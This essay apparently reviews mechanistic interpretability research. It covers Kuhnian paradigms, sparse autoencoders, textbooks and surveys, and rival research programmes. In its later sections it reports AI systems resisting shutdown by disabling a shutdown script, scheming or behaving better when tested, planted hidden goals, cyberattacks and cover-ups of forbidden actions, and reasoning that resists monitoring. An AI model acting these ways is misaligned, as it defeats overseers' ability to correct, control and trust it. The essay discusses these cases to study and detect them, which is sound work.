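| A "Jennifer Aniston" neuron in a human brain (2005) | A "Donald Trump" neuron in an artificial network (2021) |
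| "Mixed selectivity", neurons that respond to several things | Polysemantic neurons |

The best support for this comes from the essay that said the field had no paradigm. Olah and colleagues gave seven kinds of evidence that certain neurons in an image classifier called InceptionV1 detect curves. They generated images to activate the neurons as strongly as possible, and the images showed curves. They found curves in the photographs that activated the neurons most, and they tested the neurons on artificial curves. When they rotated an image, one detector gradually stopped responding and the next started. They worked out from the weights how earlier layers build the detectors, and checked that later layers use them to recognise shapes such as circles. Finally, they set the weights by hand and got neurons that behaved much like the originals.

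They described several of these tests as classic methods of visual neuroscience and thought the evidence as a whole met that field's standards. So although they had written that interpretability had no shared way of judging results, they were judging their own by the standards of an established science.

Sharkey doesn't think interpretability was lucky to inherit its paradigm from computational neuroscience. Brains are very hard to study, and computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress. But a field can have a paradigm even if its researchers are unhappy with it.

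### Two waves and perhaps a third

Sharkey sees smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within the borrowed one. Kuhn's theory allows for smaller paradigms. He wrote in his 1969 postscript that a revolution can take place in a community of fewer than 25 people and need not seem revolutionary to anyone else.

The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. Many people doubted that neural networks contained any structure humans could understand, so finding and documenting some was itself a contribution. Polysemantic neurons ended this wave. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues pointed out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the weight between them stands for 5 × 5 = 25 possible connections, which nobody can consider one at a time. Neuroscientists had reported a similar phenomenon,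 mixed selectivity, since perhaps 1998, so Sharkey thinks the crisis came from failing to borrow an idea that neuroscience already had.

The second wave began in 2022, when Elhage and colleagues published their study of superposition. Researchers stopped treating the neuron as the basic unit and looked for directions instead, using sparse autoencoders. Some of what followed looks like normal science. For example, early sparse autoencoders produced activations that were systematically too small, known as shrinkage, and several teams designed new versions to correct this.

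Other problems did not go away. Sharkey's list of anomalies, as of June 2025, included these:

- Nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. He suspects that many of the other problems follow from this one.
- Some features seem to take up several dimensions, and there is no general way to find them or to tell where one ends.
- The theory does not explain why features are arranged as they are in relation to each other.
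- Small dictionaries miss features, while larger ones split them into finer pieces or let one feature absorb part of another.
- There are several accounts of features that span layers or attention heads, and they contradict each other.
- Results on practical tasks are mixed.

Sharkey finally lost confidence in the second wave after a practical failure. According to elsiejang1's *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported in March 2025 that sparse autoencoder features did worse than simpler methods at detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. The team then gave this line of research a lower priority. Sharkey acknowledges that others still support the second wave and continue to make progress with it.

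Sharkey's candidate for a third wave is parameter decomposition, which his own team is developing. It splits a network's weights into components, instead of splitting its activations. The components have to add up to the original weights, each should do one simple job, and any input should need only a few of them. If one component stores the fact that the sky is blue, researchers should be able to remove it without changing the output on any input that does not use that fact. The basic unit is the mechanism, and a feature is whatever property of the input triggers a mechanism. Sharkey argued that this would resolve most of the anomalies in theory, but said that the methods were not yet robust enough to show it in practice and did not yet amount to a third wave. The Jacobian lens and the trained explainers of 2026 came later and still work on activations, so the next wave could take another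 direction.

### The replies

Adam Shai, another interpretability researcher, replied to Sharkey's post and agreed that the neuroscience framework was a poor one. Shai offered as weak evidence that for several years researchers have had an intelligent system that is easy to experiment on, yet the framework has not helped them make much progress.

Shai was not convinced that parameter decomposition was much of a change. He copied out part of Sharkey's argument with "activation" in place of "parameter", and it read just as well as an argument for the existing approach. Sharkey answered that his method keeps most second-wave ideas because its purpose is to solve second-wave problems. The one real difference is that a dictionary of directions can grow without limit, whereas the components of a network's weights must add up to those weights, so in theory they cannot leave out any mechanism. Another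 commenter doubted that this would help much, since researchers might explain many small components and be left with a large one they could not explain.

A commenter on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* with a background in neuroscience questioned whether interpretability inherited its ideas from that field. The commenter argued that the shared concepts seem to date from the 1960s to the 1990s, when neuroscience, psychology and AI overlapped, so it is a stretch to credit them to neuroscience, and that turning something up or down to see what changes is the most basic experiment in any science. The commenter also wondered how different interpretability would look if computational neuroscience had never existed. This is a good objection to the list of methods, but a weaker one to the standards of evidence, because Olah and colleagues explicitly took those from neuroscience.

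In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, TsviBT said that people who call interpretability "pre-paradigmatic" mean that it has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter, and asked what word they should use instead. Shai had also guessed that most people who use the word just mean that the field has no good paradigm. Another commenter, who had already published a post on the subject, thought it enough to say that the field "lacks good paradigms". The exchange ended with a proposal for a new term, "pre-good-relevant-paradigm". The argument for having a term was that fields in this condition share features that affect how people should do research in them.

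Sharkey conceded in the post itself that whether interpretability has a paradigm depends on which larger field one places it in. As a part of machine learning, he wrote, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic", because it is still struggling for recognition there and has yet to establish an agreed set of facts, concepts and practices. He chose the neuroscience view because it felt natural given how he had come to the field.

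### How much of the dispute is about words

Much of the disagreement over whether interpretability has had a paradigm is about what the word means. Both sides accept that researchers share tools and a way of talking about representations, and that nobody can say exactly what a feature is. Sharkey calls what researchers share a paradigm, while TsviBT reserves the word for something that works.

Kuhn wrote in the postscript that a paradigm primarily governs a group of researchers rather than a subject matter, so the analysis should begin by identifying the group. Most people in the newer community did not train as neuroscientists, and some came from outside machine learning. Sharkey's account of the first crisis also counts against his view that researchers shared the paradigm of computational neuroscience, because polysemantic neurons should not have surprised them if they had. They seem to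 have borrowed only parts of it.

Borrowed concepts are not exemplars either, the solved problems that Kuhn called paradigms in the narrower sense. The idea that networks represent things is a general belief, and ablation is a technique. A student can learn both without seeing a problem solved. The closest thing to a borrowed exemplar is work in Hubel and Wiesel's tradition, which shows how to establish what a single neuron responds to. Research on curve detectors follows that model, and Olah and colleagues reported that all seven of its kinds of evidence, slightly adapted, also worked for a less intuitive family of neurons. These neurons respond to fine detail on one side of an image patch and coarse detail on the other, which helps to find the edges of objects. Kuhn thought scientists used exemplars in this way, solving a new problem by treating it like an old one.

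However, this exemplar explains only what a unit responds to, and many researchers now want to know how a model produces a whole behaviour. Neuroscience had no comparable solution for them to borrow. One reader of Sharkey's post recommended a 2017 paper in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tried neuroscience methods on a microprocessor. Engineers know exactly how a microprocessor works, but the methods failed to reveal how it was organised. For whole behaviours, interpretability needs its own exemplars, such as the induction circuit, and it is an open question whether those are good enough.

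"Crisis" may also be too strong a word for the state of the second wave. In Kuhn's crises, researchers lose confidence they once had, but many researchers in the second wave were trying the same method without having agreed that it worked. Olah had done more than almost anyone to start the wave, yet at its height he and Jermyn wrote that features were up for debate. The puzzles researchers solved, such as shrinkage, were often about the tool. A sparse autoencoder without shrinkage gives more accurate activations, but its directions may still not be the ones the network uses.

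### Choosing a project

Shai asked what a typical researcher should do differently if the field has a mediocre paradigm instead of none. Sharkey replied that he was "not actually sure if this is very action-relevant". He might once have told people to read more neuroscience to save some time, though not a huge amount. Now he thinks interpretability has largely overtaken computational neuroscience as a source of useful ideas.

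Sharkey and Shai probably do disagree about how far current ideas are from the right ones, which matters for choosing a project. Sharkey expects he would put them closer than Shai would. A researcher who thinks they are close should pick an anomaly and change the method until the anomaly disappears, as Sharkey's team is trying to do. One who thinks they are far off has less reason to spend a year improving sparse autoencoders.

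For that second researcher, Olah and Jermyn recommend looking closely at the data before deciding what to measure. They distrust numerical scores until someone has shown that the scores track the intended property. They learned this partly from a change to their own dictionary-learning method, which looked promising in the summary statistics until they inspected the features and realized the statistics were misleading. They look for patterns too intricate to be noise or a by-product of the instrument, like those in the first drawings of cells under a microscope, but warn that it is very easy to fool oneself this way.

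Either researcher would benefit from reading the older work on language models first. Saphra and Wiegreffe recall that by 2019, studies had shown that many probes, in badly designed experiments, seemed to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. They argue that newer methods, including sparse autoencoders, have many of the same weaknesses. Beginners can easily miss this because the reading lists in popular guides to mechanistic interpretability often start in 2021 or 2022.

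## The case for consolidating now

The strongest case for consolidating now is that researchers who lack a common theory may still have a lot of common experience. A book that collected the mistakes they have already found could help beginners even if nobody could say exactly what a feature is.

In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) argue that the field was right to start out free-form, but that researchers have now learned enough to begin setting standards for experiments. They suggest starting with guidelines, which could later grow into "canonical textbooks or reference manuals". Other researchers have already started writing such material.

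### A survey built like a textbook

Barez and colleagues published their survey in November 2026. It has 27 authors and more than 180 pages, about 50 of them references. Fazl Barez and Tung-Yu Wu at Oxford were the core contributors, and the five senior advisers include the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. Naomi Saphra, who had documented the split between the field's two communities, is also an author. Barez and colleagues thank both Neel Nanda, who wants methods that help with concrete safety problems, and Leo Gao, who wants a full understanding of how networks work.

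The order of the chapters suggests what Barez and colleagues thought researchers have in common. Definitions and basic hypotheses come first, followed by about 70 pages of methods. Rival goals come only after these, followed by safety applications and open problems. For each method, the group set out to state what it assumes about the network, what kind of claim it can support and how strong that claim is. For example, changing a behaviour by editing activations supports a much weaker claim than identifying the mechanism behind it.

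The survey also looks like a textbook. Blue boxes hold definitions, green ones worked examples and red ones warnings about common misreadings. Readers can reproduce key findings in a set of code notebooks, similar to the exercises that Kuhn thought students really learn from. Fleck described handbook editors who dropped authors' names and most of their doubts. In the survey, however, each citation includes the authors' names and is coloured orange for formally published work or green for work that has not been through peer review.

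Teachers are already using the survey. According to the University of Oxford's *Survey explores how understanding AI could help make it safer*, it has informed teaching at the University of Edinburgh and will be the basis of Barez's Oxford course, "Interpretability for AI Safety", in the term that starts in January 2027. It will also contribute to a handbook on the same subject. Before it appeared, teachers used earlier survey articles in place of a textbook. The set reading for a lecture in the University of Edinburgh's *ATNLP* course is four sections of a 2024 review by Leonard Bereska and Efstratios Gavves.

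### Earlier books and reviews

That review, Bereska and Gavves's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), already called for clearer concepts and common standards. In January 2025, Sharkey and colleagues instead organised the field by its unsolved problems. They divided reverse engineering into three steps (split the network into parts, describe what each part does, test the descriptions) and listed what researchers could not yet do at each one. Apollo Research, a research organisation, combined the views of 29 authors on behalf of Schmidt Sciences, a funder, and noted that the result did not necessarily reflect any one author's views. The journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* published Sharkey and colleagues' review that September.

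Only two people, Stella Biderman and Mor Geva, co-wrote both "Open Problems" and the 2026 survey. The two groups still name several of the same problems, including how to test whether a description of a network is correct, how to build fair benchmarks, and whether methods developed on one kind of model work on others. Agreement between two groups with so little overlap is fairly good evidence that researchers in the field share a set of questions.

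*The Structure and Interpretation of Deep Networks*, the class handbook from Northeastern University, is more modest. Its chapters cover representation, computation and learning, and it ends with student projects on topics such as how the language model GPT-2 handles time series.

Christoph Molnar's *Interpretable Machine Learning* is the online textbook for the older threads of interpretability. It covers methods such as SHAP, which uses a rule from game theory to divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The rule doesn't depend on what happens inside the model, so a discovery about superposition would not make the chapter on SHAP wrong. Barez and colleagues point out that different methods of this type can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction. A textbook of methods can evidently be useful before anyone has settled which explanation is right. Molnar's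 book is weaker evidence that someone could write a lasting account of what networks contain, because most of its methods don't use a network's internals.

### The size of the field

Conferences and courses show how many people a textbook might serve, though Kuhn warned that they are weak evidence of a paradigm. Researchers have held mechanistic interpretability workshops at three major machine-learning conferences, in 2024, 2025 and 2026. More than 600 people attended the second, according to Lee and Arcuschin Moreno's *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability*. The language researchers' older workshop, BlackboxNLP (2026), reached its ninth edition and added a special track on reproducibility and reliability. A regional series, NEMI (2026), held its third meeting in Boston in August.

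Stanford received more than 200 applications for the first run of its interpretability course in spring 2026, far more than the staff had expected. One of the instructors and the course manager work for Goodfire, an interpretability company. Northeastern University (2026) had started its own course in January, and the two timetables share many topics, including probes, steering, input attribution and causal interventions such as patching. Neither has a session named after sparse autoencoders, although Stanford's course description mentions them, so the shared topics are mostly methods that predate the surge of work on them. People outside universities can learn from ARENA, a public training curriculum, and use shared tools such as Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the features researchers have found.

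The field is less settled in how it publishes. *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* describes the 2026 workshop as non-archival, meaning it produced no formal publications and accepted unfinished work. *An alignment journal features and policies*, by the founders of a new journal for AI alignment research, argues that workshops are poor filters for quality and that online forums scrutinize a few popular papers closely and most others very little. Goodfire similarly complains that researchers have described some high-priority directions only in the "related work" sections of papers.

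### What written standards could do

The most immediate benefit of consolidation would be to stop newcomers from repeating known errors. In a common form of patching, researchers run a model on an altered input, replace one part's activation with its value from the normal run, and measure how far this restores the right answer. Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of measure can change which parts look important.

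An invented example shows how. Let d be the model's score for the right answer minus its score for the wrong one. If those are the only two possible answers, the probability of the right one is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−d))

Suppose that a researcher restores two attention heads, one at a time, on two altered prompts:

| Head restored | d on prompt 1 | d on prompt 2 | Average rise in d | Average rise in p |
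|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 → 7 | 0 → 0 | 1.5 | 0.9 percentage points |
| B | 4 → 4 | 0 → 1 | 0.5 | 11.6 percentage points |

Head A matters three times as much as head B by the first measure, but B matters about 13 times as much as A by the second. On the first prompt, the model already assigned the right answer a probability of about 98%, so head A could hardly raise it. Someone who reported only one of these measures could name the wrong head even with correct code.

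Lan and colleagues list similar pitfalls for other methods, each with a check. They say that researchers who train a probe should follow it with an intervention, and that those who claim a feature represents a concept should look for cases where the concept is present but the feature does not activate. They describe these checks as high-level and well known, so the value of writing them down depends on whether researchers who know the checks still skip them, or whether reviewers fail to notice when checks are missing.

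Some evidence suggests that reviewers miss problems. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes MechEvalAgent, an automated system that checks the plan, code and results of a study as well as the written paper. In a test on 30 pieces of interpretability research by people and AI agents, it found 51 issues that human reviewers had overlooked. Such checks can reveal, for example, that a researcher quietly replaced the planned method with one that gave a better result, but they cannot establish that the proposed mechanism is the one the network uses.

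Written standards could also help results accumulate. Lan and colleagues blame differences in method for the confusion over how small networks learn group operations. They cite a precedent from biology, MIAME, which lists the minimum that researchers must report about a microarray experiment (one that measures the activity of many genes at once). This lets other laboratories interpret the experiment, repeat it and compare it with their own. MIAME is a better example for interpretability to follow than a physics textbook, because it does not require biologists to agree on a theory of how genes work.

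Much of what researchers know about each other's papers, such as failed replications, small counterexamples and corrections, never reaches a journal. It is scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages, where newcomers may not find it. Lan and colleagues want a public platform to collect this material, with guidelines that anyone can challenge and revise. They note that leading groups already check their own work rigorously, so the platform would mainly help people without such colleagues. Kaiser's history of Feynman diagrams is a reason for caution, since physicists seldom learned that technique from written instructions alone.

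The most urgent argument is that safety decisions cannot wait for a finished theory. Developers release new models every few months, and Anthropic already uses interpretability in its audits before release. Lan and colleagues argue that hospitals and makers of autonomous systems cannot make full use of findings that nobody has certified. A standard for wording conclusions would help even now. Barez and colleagues suggest that auditors who have examined only the parts with the top 10% of attribution scores should say they found no deception circuit among those parts, rather than that "no deception circuit exists".

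Urgency is a good reason to state a method's limits, but it is not evidence that the method works. Barez and colleagues call the assumption that understanding a model's mechanisms makes the model safer "largely untested". A rule requiring developers to use a particular method would depend on that assumption, but a rule about how to report findings would not.

### What the survey treats as agreed

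Some of the survey's content is unlikely to change, such as the arithmetic of a transformer. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, so researchers can write a late activation as the sum of the original input and the outputs of all earlier layers. The operations behind probing and patching are also clear. Barez and colleagues also state many of the known failures with confidence, for example that a sparse autoencoder can rebuild an activation accurately without computing it the way the network does.

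They are much less confident about what networks represent. They say that the four core hypotheses, which include superposition and the idea that networks represent concepts as directions, are "not yet rigorously proven". They call the idea about directions a useful approximation in some settings. They present their five-part scheme for judging explanations as a starting point, and describe six research programmes with different goals without choosing between them. They also write that the scope and standards of the field are "still evolving".

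Terms still change meaning even within the survey. When they set out its scope, Barez and colleagues require mechanistic analysis to include an intervention that tests a cause, but their later boxed definition requires only that a study examine a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour. Saphra and Wiegreffe had identified this ambiguity two years earlier. Barez and colleagues also say that people may be unable to understand some concepts, then describe features as representations of human-interpretable concepts, then omit that condition from the formal definition. If 27 authors working on one document did not fully settle what these words mean, a textbook is unlikely to do so soon, though it could still give each meaning its own name.

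*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) is harsher about the methods. It grades four families of methods on whether their claims can be proved wrong, whether others can reproduce them and whether they predict behaviour. No family passes all three tests. Probing clearly passes only the reproducibility test, and sparse autoencoders fail that one.

These documents support consolidating the definitions of methods, their known failures and the rules for reporting results. They give much less support to a textbook on how language models work. Three of the seven people who wrote the call for guidelines, including Barez, also worked on the survey, so the two are not fully independent. Both groups argue for a consolidation that can be revised. Lan and colleagues say nobody should trust an auditing system until researchers have tested and refined it in practice, and they want to avoid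 fixing assumptions too early.

### A textbook of questions and errors

A textbook of shared questions and known errors could keep the disputes that Kuhn said science textbooks leave out. A chapter on group operations could present all three explanations in the order they appeared, with an exercise on which experiment would have exposed the gap in the first. A textbook of established theory would normally give only the last, so students would not learn how convincing the earlier ones had looked. A textbook of questions and errors could also include rival definitions of a feature, failed experiments, and exercises where the right answer is that the evidence does not support a conclusion.

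Some teachers already work this way. Students in the seminar listed on Northeastern University's *Actionable Interpretability* page read two papers on "interpretability illusions", explanations that look right but fail further tests, and a third paper called "Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm". A UC Berkeley reading group, *AI Interpretability* (2026), spends its first four weeks on what interpretability is for and its last two on when it works.

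Parts of such a book would still go out of date. Advice on the failures of sparse autoencoders will matter only while people use them. Other errors have outlasted the methods in which researchers first found them. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues showed that some saliency maps hardly depended on what the network had learned. Saphra and Wiegreffe recalled that probes had a related problem. The announcement of IPAM's *Foundations of Interpretability* (2026), a workshop at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, also warns that an untrained model can yield visually compelling explanations. The advice to also run every method on an untrained network would probably remain useful through several changes of method.

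Besides a catalogue of errors, the book would need solved problems that researchers trust, because in Kuhn's account students learn to solve new problems by copying solutions that worked. Someone who knew every trap in patching could avoid a bad explanation and still not know what a good one looks like.

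## Rival research programmes and what each counts as success

Researchers disagree about what a good explanation looks like partly because they want explanations for different purposes. The disagreement became public in December 2025. On 1 December, Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks and would work on concrete safety problems instead. Four days later, Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, defended the goal that Nanda's team had dropped. A third proposal, to train AI systems to do the explaining, also appeared that month. In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had also spent years pursuing full understanding, said it too had turned to work with nearer-term results.

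### The case for full understanding

*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025) gives two reasons for trying to understand neural networks fully, even though less ambitious methods produce useful results sooner.

One argument is an analogy with debugging. A programmer can look for a fault by adding lines that print the values of variables, but each run gives only a little information, and the picture that builds up may be misleading. With a debugger, which pauses the program and shows its internal state, the programmer often discovers several wrong assumptions at once. Gao thinks mechanistic understanding would help in the same way, especially when two explanations predict the same outward behaviour. For example, if a model behaves well in every test, more tests of the same kind won't show whether it has the aims its developers wanted or is scheming, which means hiding its real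 aims until the tests are over.

The other reason is that Gao expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, to look very different from current models. If nobody knows why a safety method works, it may stop working without warning, like software that someone fixed by toggling settings until the fault went away. Researchers who know why a method works can better predict which changes would break it.

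This is a good argument for understanding safety methods, but a complete account of one network may consist mostly of facts that apply only to that network. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), which announced the team's change of course, says that much existing interpretability work transfers badly. It suggests that people worried about new kinds of AI study topics that have stayed relevant across several designs, such as superposition.

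Gao has no watertight definition of full understanding but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. In one test, researchers use a written explanation of when a feature activates to predict its activations, then replace the real values in the network with these predictions. If the explanation is right, the network should perform as well as before. Another test, causal scrubbing, checks a proposed circuit by swapping in activations from other inputs wherever the proposed circuit implies the swap should make no difference.

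Every existing technique scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests Gao and colleagues can devise, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao takes this to mean that the field has plenty of room to improve, and proposes moving to stricter tests step by step. But stricter tests produce less impressive results than the looser ones colleagues use, so few researchers want to publish papers using them. Techniques would also score zero if the goal were impossible, and Gao concedes that it may be. The weaker tests give better evidence of progress. On these, Gao's team has found far simpler circuits than researchers had in 2022, though in models it trained for the purpose.

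The next target would be an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT language model, from 2018. Gao expects that studying it would teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2, and so on for larger models.

The programme gained unexpected support in November 2026 from Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, who had worked with Olah on "Zoom In". In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its early evidence of superposition and that people can now understand most neurons in modern models directly. Cammarata wants "rapid normal science on the network itself", with AI agents running many of the experiments. If Cammarata is right, one of the main obstacles to full understanding is much smaller than most researchers thought, though they would still have to explain how the neurons work together.

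### Google DeepMind changes course

Google DeepMind changed its approach for two kinds of reason. The first was that models had become more interesting to study. They now showed behaviour that safety researchers had only predicted, such as behaving better because they recognised they were being tested. Researchers could also train a hidden goal into a model and check whether a method found it.

The second was disappointment with progress, including the team's own. Sparse autoencoders left part of each activation unexplained, and the team saw no sign that this error would go away. Networks also compensate when researchers remove a part, which makes ablation results hard to interpret. Today's models write long chains of reasoning, choose words partly at random and call outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single prediction.

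The team suspects that networks contain some legible structure, which accounts for the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. It thinks interpretability's successes have come from the legible structure, and it is content to leave much of the tail unexplained. Gao's programme has to deal with the tail as well. The team still calls reverse-engineering one bet among several and does not want it to stop, and its advice is about where an additional researcher would do the most good.

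To avoid fooling themselves, the team's researchers start from a goal that matters for future AI, which they call a North Star. They then choose a proxy task that stands in for the goal and can be measured on today's models. If the goal is to find hidden aims in powerful future systems, the proxy task could be to plant an aim in a current model and ask researchers who don't know what it is to find it. A proxy is good if success on it would make people more confident of reaching the real goal.

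Proxies can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing "I should lie now", could get a perfect score and still miss strategic deception. The team makes the same criticism of the hidden-aim exercise. The investigators' document collection included some obviously suspicious documents from the model's training, so some solutions amounted to a clever text search.

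A proxy task can also test understanding. Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin studied what a model gains from training to reason at length. They compared its predictions, token by token, with those of the base model it was trained from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. Given the word "Wait", the base model could continue fairly well. Perhaps it could already backtrack but didn't do so at the right times. To test this, the researchers generated text with the base model and used the reasoning model only to signal when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, which supports this account of what training had added, although nobody had traced a circuit.

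The team also recommends trying the simplest methods first. In one investigation, Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems on a computer that was due to shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when told to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The researchers read its written reasoning and found that the model was confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took absolute priority, the model always complied. Palisade, another research group, later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted even with that kind of instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

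That investigation did not involve looking at activations. Google DeepMind accepts that its new programme is broader than mechanistic interpretability. The programme covers any work that explains a model's behaviour, by any method, and any use of a model's internals, whether or not that use explains anything. A textbook for this programme would have to include prompting, and would probably be organised more by safety problem than by part of the network.

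The programmes also study different models. The team doesn't think toy models or small language models such as GPT-2 Small are good default subjects, because findings about them may not generalise. Gao thinks small models are the place to start.

### Judging work by the decisions it changes

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, make a similar demand but do not limit it to safety. They call interpretability work actionable if it leads people to make decisions outside the field that they would not otherwise have made. For example, a developer might remove bad training data, or a doctor might overrule a prediction.

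Orgad and colleagues rate work by how precisely it specifies an action and how well anyone has tested that action. A paper that says its findings "could inform safety research" scores low on both. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, reviewers flagged 21.8% of submissions as not actionable enough. Orgad and colleagues also object to comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which they call "grading on a curve", and want comparisons with ordinary alternatives such as prompting or further training.

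An explanation can change a decision and still be wrong, so usefulness alone is not enough. Orgad and colleagues account for this by also asking whether researchers have identified the parts of a model that cause a behaviour, and whether changing those parts leaves other behaviour unchanged. They add that the right explanation depends on the user. A radiologist, for example, needs to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, and a list of interacting layers would not help.

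The main objection is that nobody can predict which findings will prove useful. David Bau, who runs an interpretability group at Northeastern University, answered Nanda's post at a conference workshop. His answer drew on the history of Venetian glassmaking and was later published as *In Defense of Curiosity* (2025). Orgad and colleagues summarise Bau as arguing for curiosity-driven research because researchers do not yet know which techniques will lead to action. One of their own examples supports him. In 2021 Mor Geva and colleagues described some transformer layers as a memory that matches patterns to stored information. They recommended no particular action, but others later used the idea to edit facts in models. Orgad and colleagues reply that they want to keep track of actionability without requiring it of every paper. That is reasonable, but reviewers often turn such criteria into requirements.

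### Anthropic moves for a different reason

In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says the Anthropic team's old agenda was to understand networks fully by splitting them into interpretable components and explaining how these interact. Over the past year the team has moved towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting bad intentions that models don't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It still does some basic science on how models think and generalise.

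In 2025 Google DeepMind found written reasoning so informative that researchers often did not need a model's internals. Lindsey fears this is changing. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If models do more of their thinking internally, developers will have to inspect activations to find faults that written reasoning used to reveal.

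Lindsey also points to incidents in which Claude and other systems carried out cyberattacks on real targets or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" at the time, and interpretability researchers are an obvious group to ask.

The reasons Lindsey puts first show that safety teams want help now, which is weak evidence that full understanding is impossible. The practical effect on the field may still be large, because two of its best-known teams have made full reverse-engineering a lower priority.

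Lindsey's way of working is looser than the one Google DeepMind recommends. Nanda's team advises researchers to limit open-ended exploration to a fixed period, ideally about two weeks, and then look for a task that confirms what they found. Lindsey finds such tasks useful at the end but is wary of using them to guide the research. Christina Lu, working with Lindsey, began a project with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two without a clear goal. They eventually found a direction in the activations that seemed to correspond to the model's assistant persona. They asked only afterwards whether keeping activations high along it made the model harder to manipulate. Google DeepMind accepts that setting a task at the start might have led nowhere. It credits the success partly to Lindsey's judgement and partly to early access to new models, which few researchers have.

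### Training a model to explain a model

*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) agrees with the pragmatic view that researchers need concrete tasks to keep them from fooling themselves, and with the ambitious view that networks build complicated computations out of simpler ones, so a good explanation has to use that structure. The post proposes training an AI assistant on a task that it can do well only by learning about another model's internals. More data and computing power should then produce a better assistant.

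Its example is the Predictive Concept Decoder. An encoder compresses a model's activations into a short list of active concepts, and a decoder predicts what the model will write from that list alone. Developers first train the pair on a large amount of web text, which needs no human labels because the model's own output serves as the answer. They then train it further to answer users' questions. All the decoder's information about the activations comes through the list, which people can read.

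Other trained explainers have a bottleneck in a different place or none at all. In Fraser-Taliante and colleagues' natural language autoencoder, the bottleneck is the text from which a second model rebuilds the activation. An activation oracle has no readable intermediate step. It is a language model that receives another model's activations directly and answers questions about them. Developers train it on questions with known answers, such as what the original text was about.

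All of these can produce claims that the activation does not support. Suppose an activation encodes only that a user is asking about the dose of a medicine. An explainer that has learned from its training text that nurses often ask such questions might write that the user is a nurse. If the second model can still rebuild the activation from that explanation, the reward does little to discourage the unsupported claim. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge this risk in a passage that yogesh (2026) quotes in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*. They also write that users cannot tell which part of an activation led to an explanation.

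A list of concepts makes a decoder's made-up claims easier to catch, because a reader can check whether the answer follows from the list, but the decoder can still guess beyond it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* suggests rewarding assistants for claims that people can test, which would help with questions that have a checkable answer. It also argues that with enough data and a large enough assistant, the assistant should come to understand the other model completely. Even then, people would have only the assistant's answers, because the assistant is itself a network they cannot read.

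### Smaller programmes

Some researchers study how structure forms during training instead of taking the finished network apart. Many of them use singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. They use it to measure how complex the network's current solution is, and a sudden change in this measure may mean the network has learned a new mechanism. Gao hopes the theory can explain why networks generalise to new data.

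Computational mechanics starts from what a perfect predictor has to keep track of. Suppose someone picks a fair coin or a two-headed coin with equal probability and keeps tossing it. After n heads in a row, the probability that the coin has two heads is

p = 2ⁿ / (2ⁿ + 1)

After three heads, p is 8/9, and the chance of another head is 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18. A network that predicts these tosses perfectly must carry some equivalent of p in its activations. For more complicated sources, the theory predicts how such beliefs should be arranged geometrically in the network's activations. Researchers can state this prediction before they look for the arrangement, which is an advantage by Lakatos's standard. But nobody knows the true source of ordinary text the way they know the rules of a coin game, which limits the programme.

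Others would build models that people can understand from the start. Orgad and colleagues cite Cynthia Rudin, who argued in 2019 that researchers should do this instead of explaining opaque models afterwards. A concept bottleneck model, for example, first expresses its input in concepts that people have defined, and then makes a prediction. Google DeepMind sees some progress but no sign that such techniques will become cheap enough for the most capable models. Gao's sparse models also belong partly to this programme, because the team trains them to be easier to interpret.

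### Is the mechanistic aim a mistake?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued in their 2025 essay *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that complex systems can seldom be explained concisely in terms of their smallest parts, and that researchers should start from larger patterns in a network's representations.

The linguist and AI researcher Christopher Potts answered several objections of this kind in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), written for a meeting that Goodfire and Anthropic organised. Some skeptics think faithful explanations of powerful networks must be too complicated to use. Potts replies that networks are closed, deterministic systems that people built, so they should be easier to understand than living things, which biologists have not given up trying to explain. This argument supports interpretability better than it supports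 full reverse-engineering. Biologists explain selected processes at whatever level works, which is close to what Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend, and none of them has a complete account of an organism.

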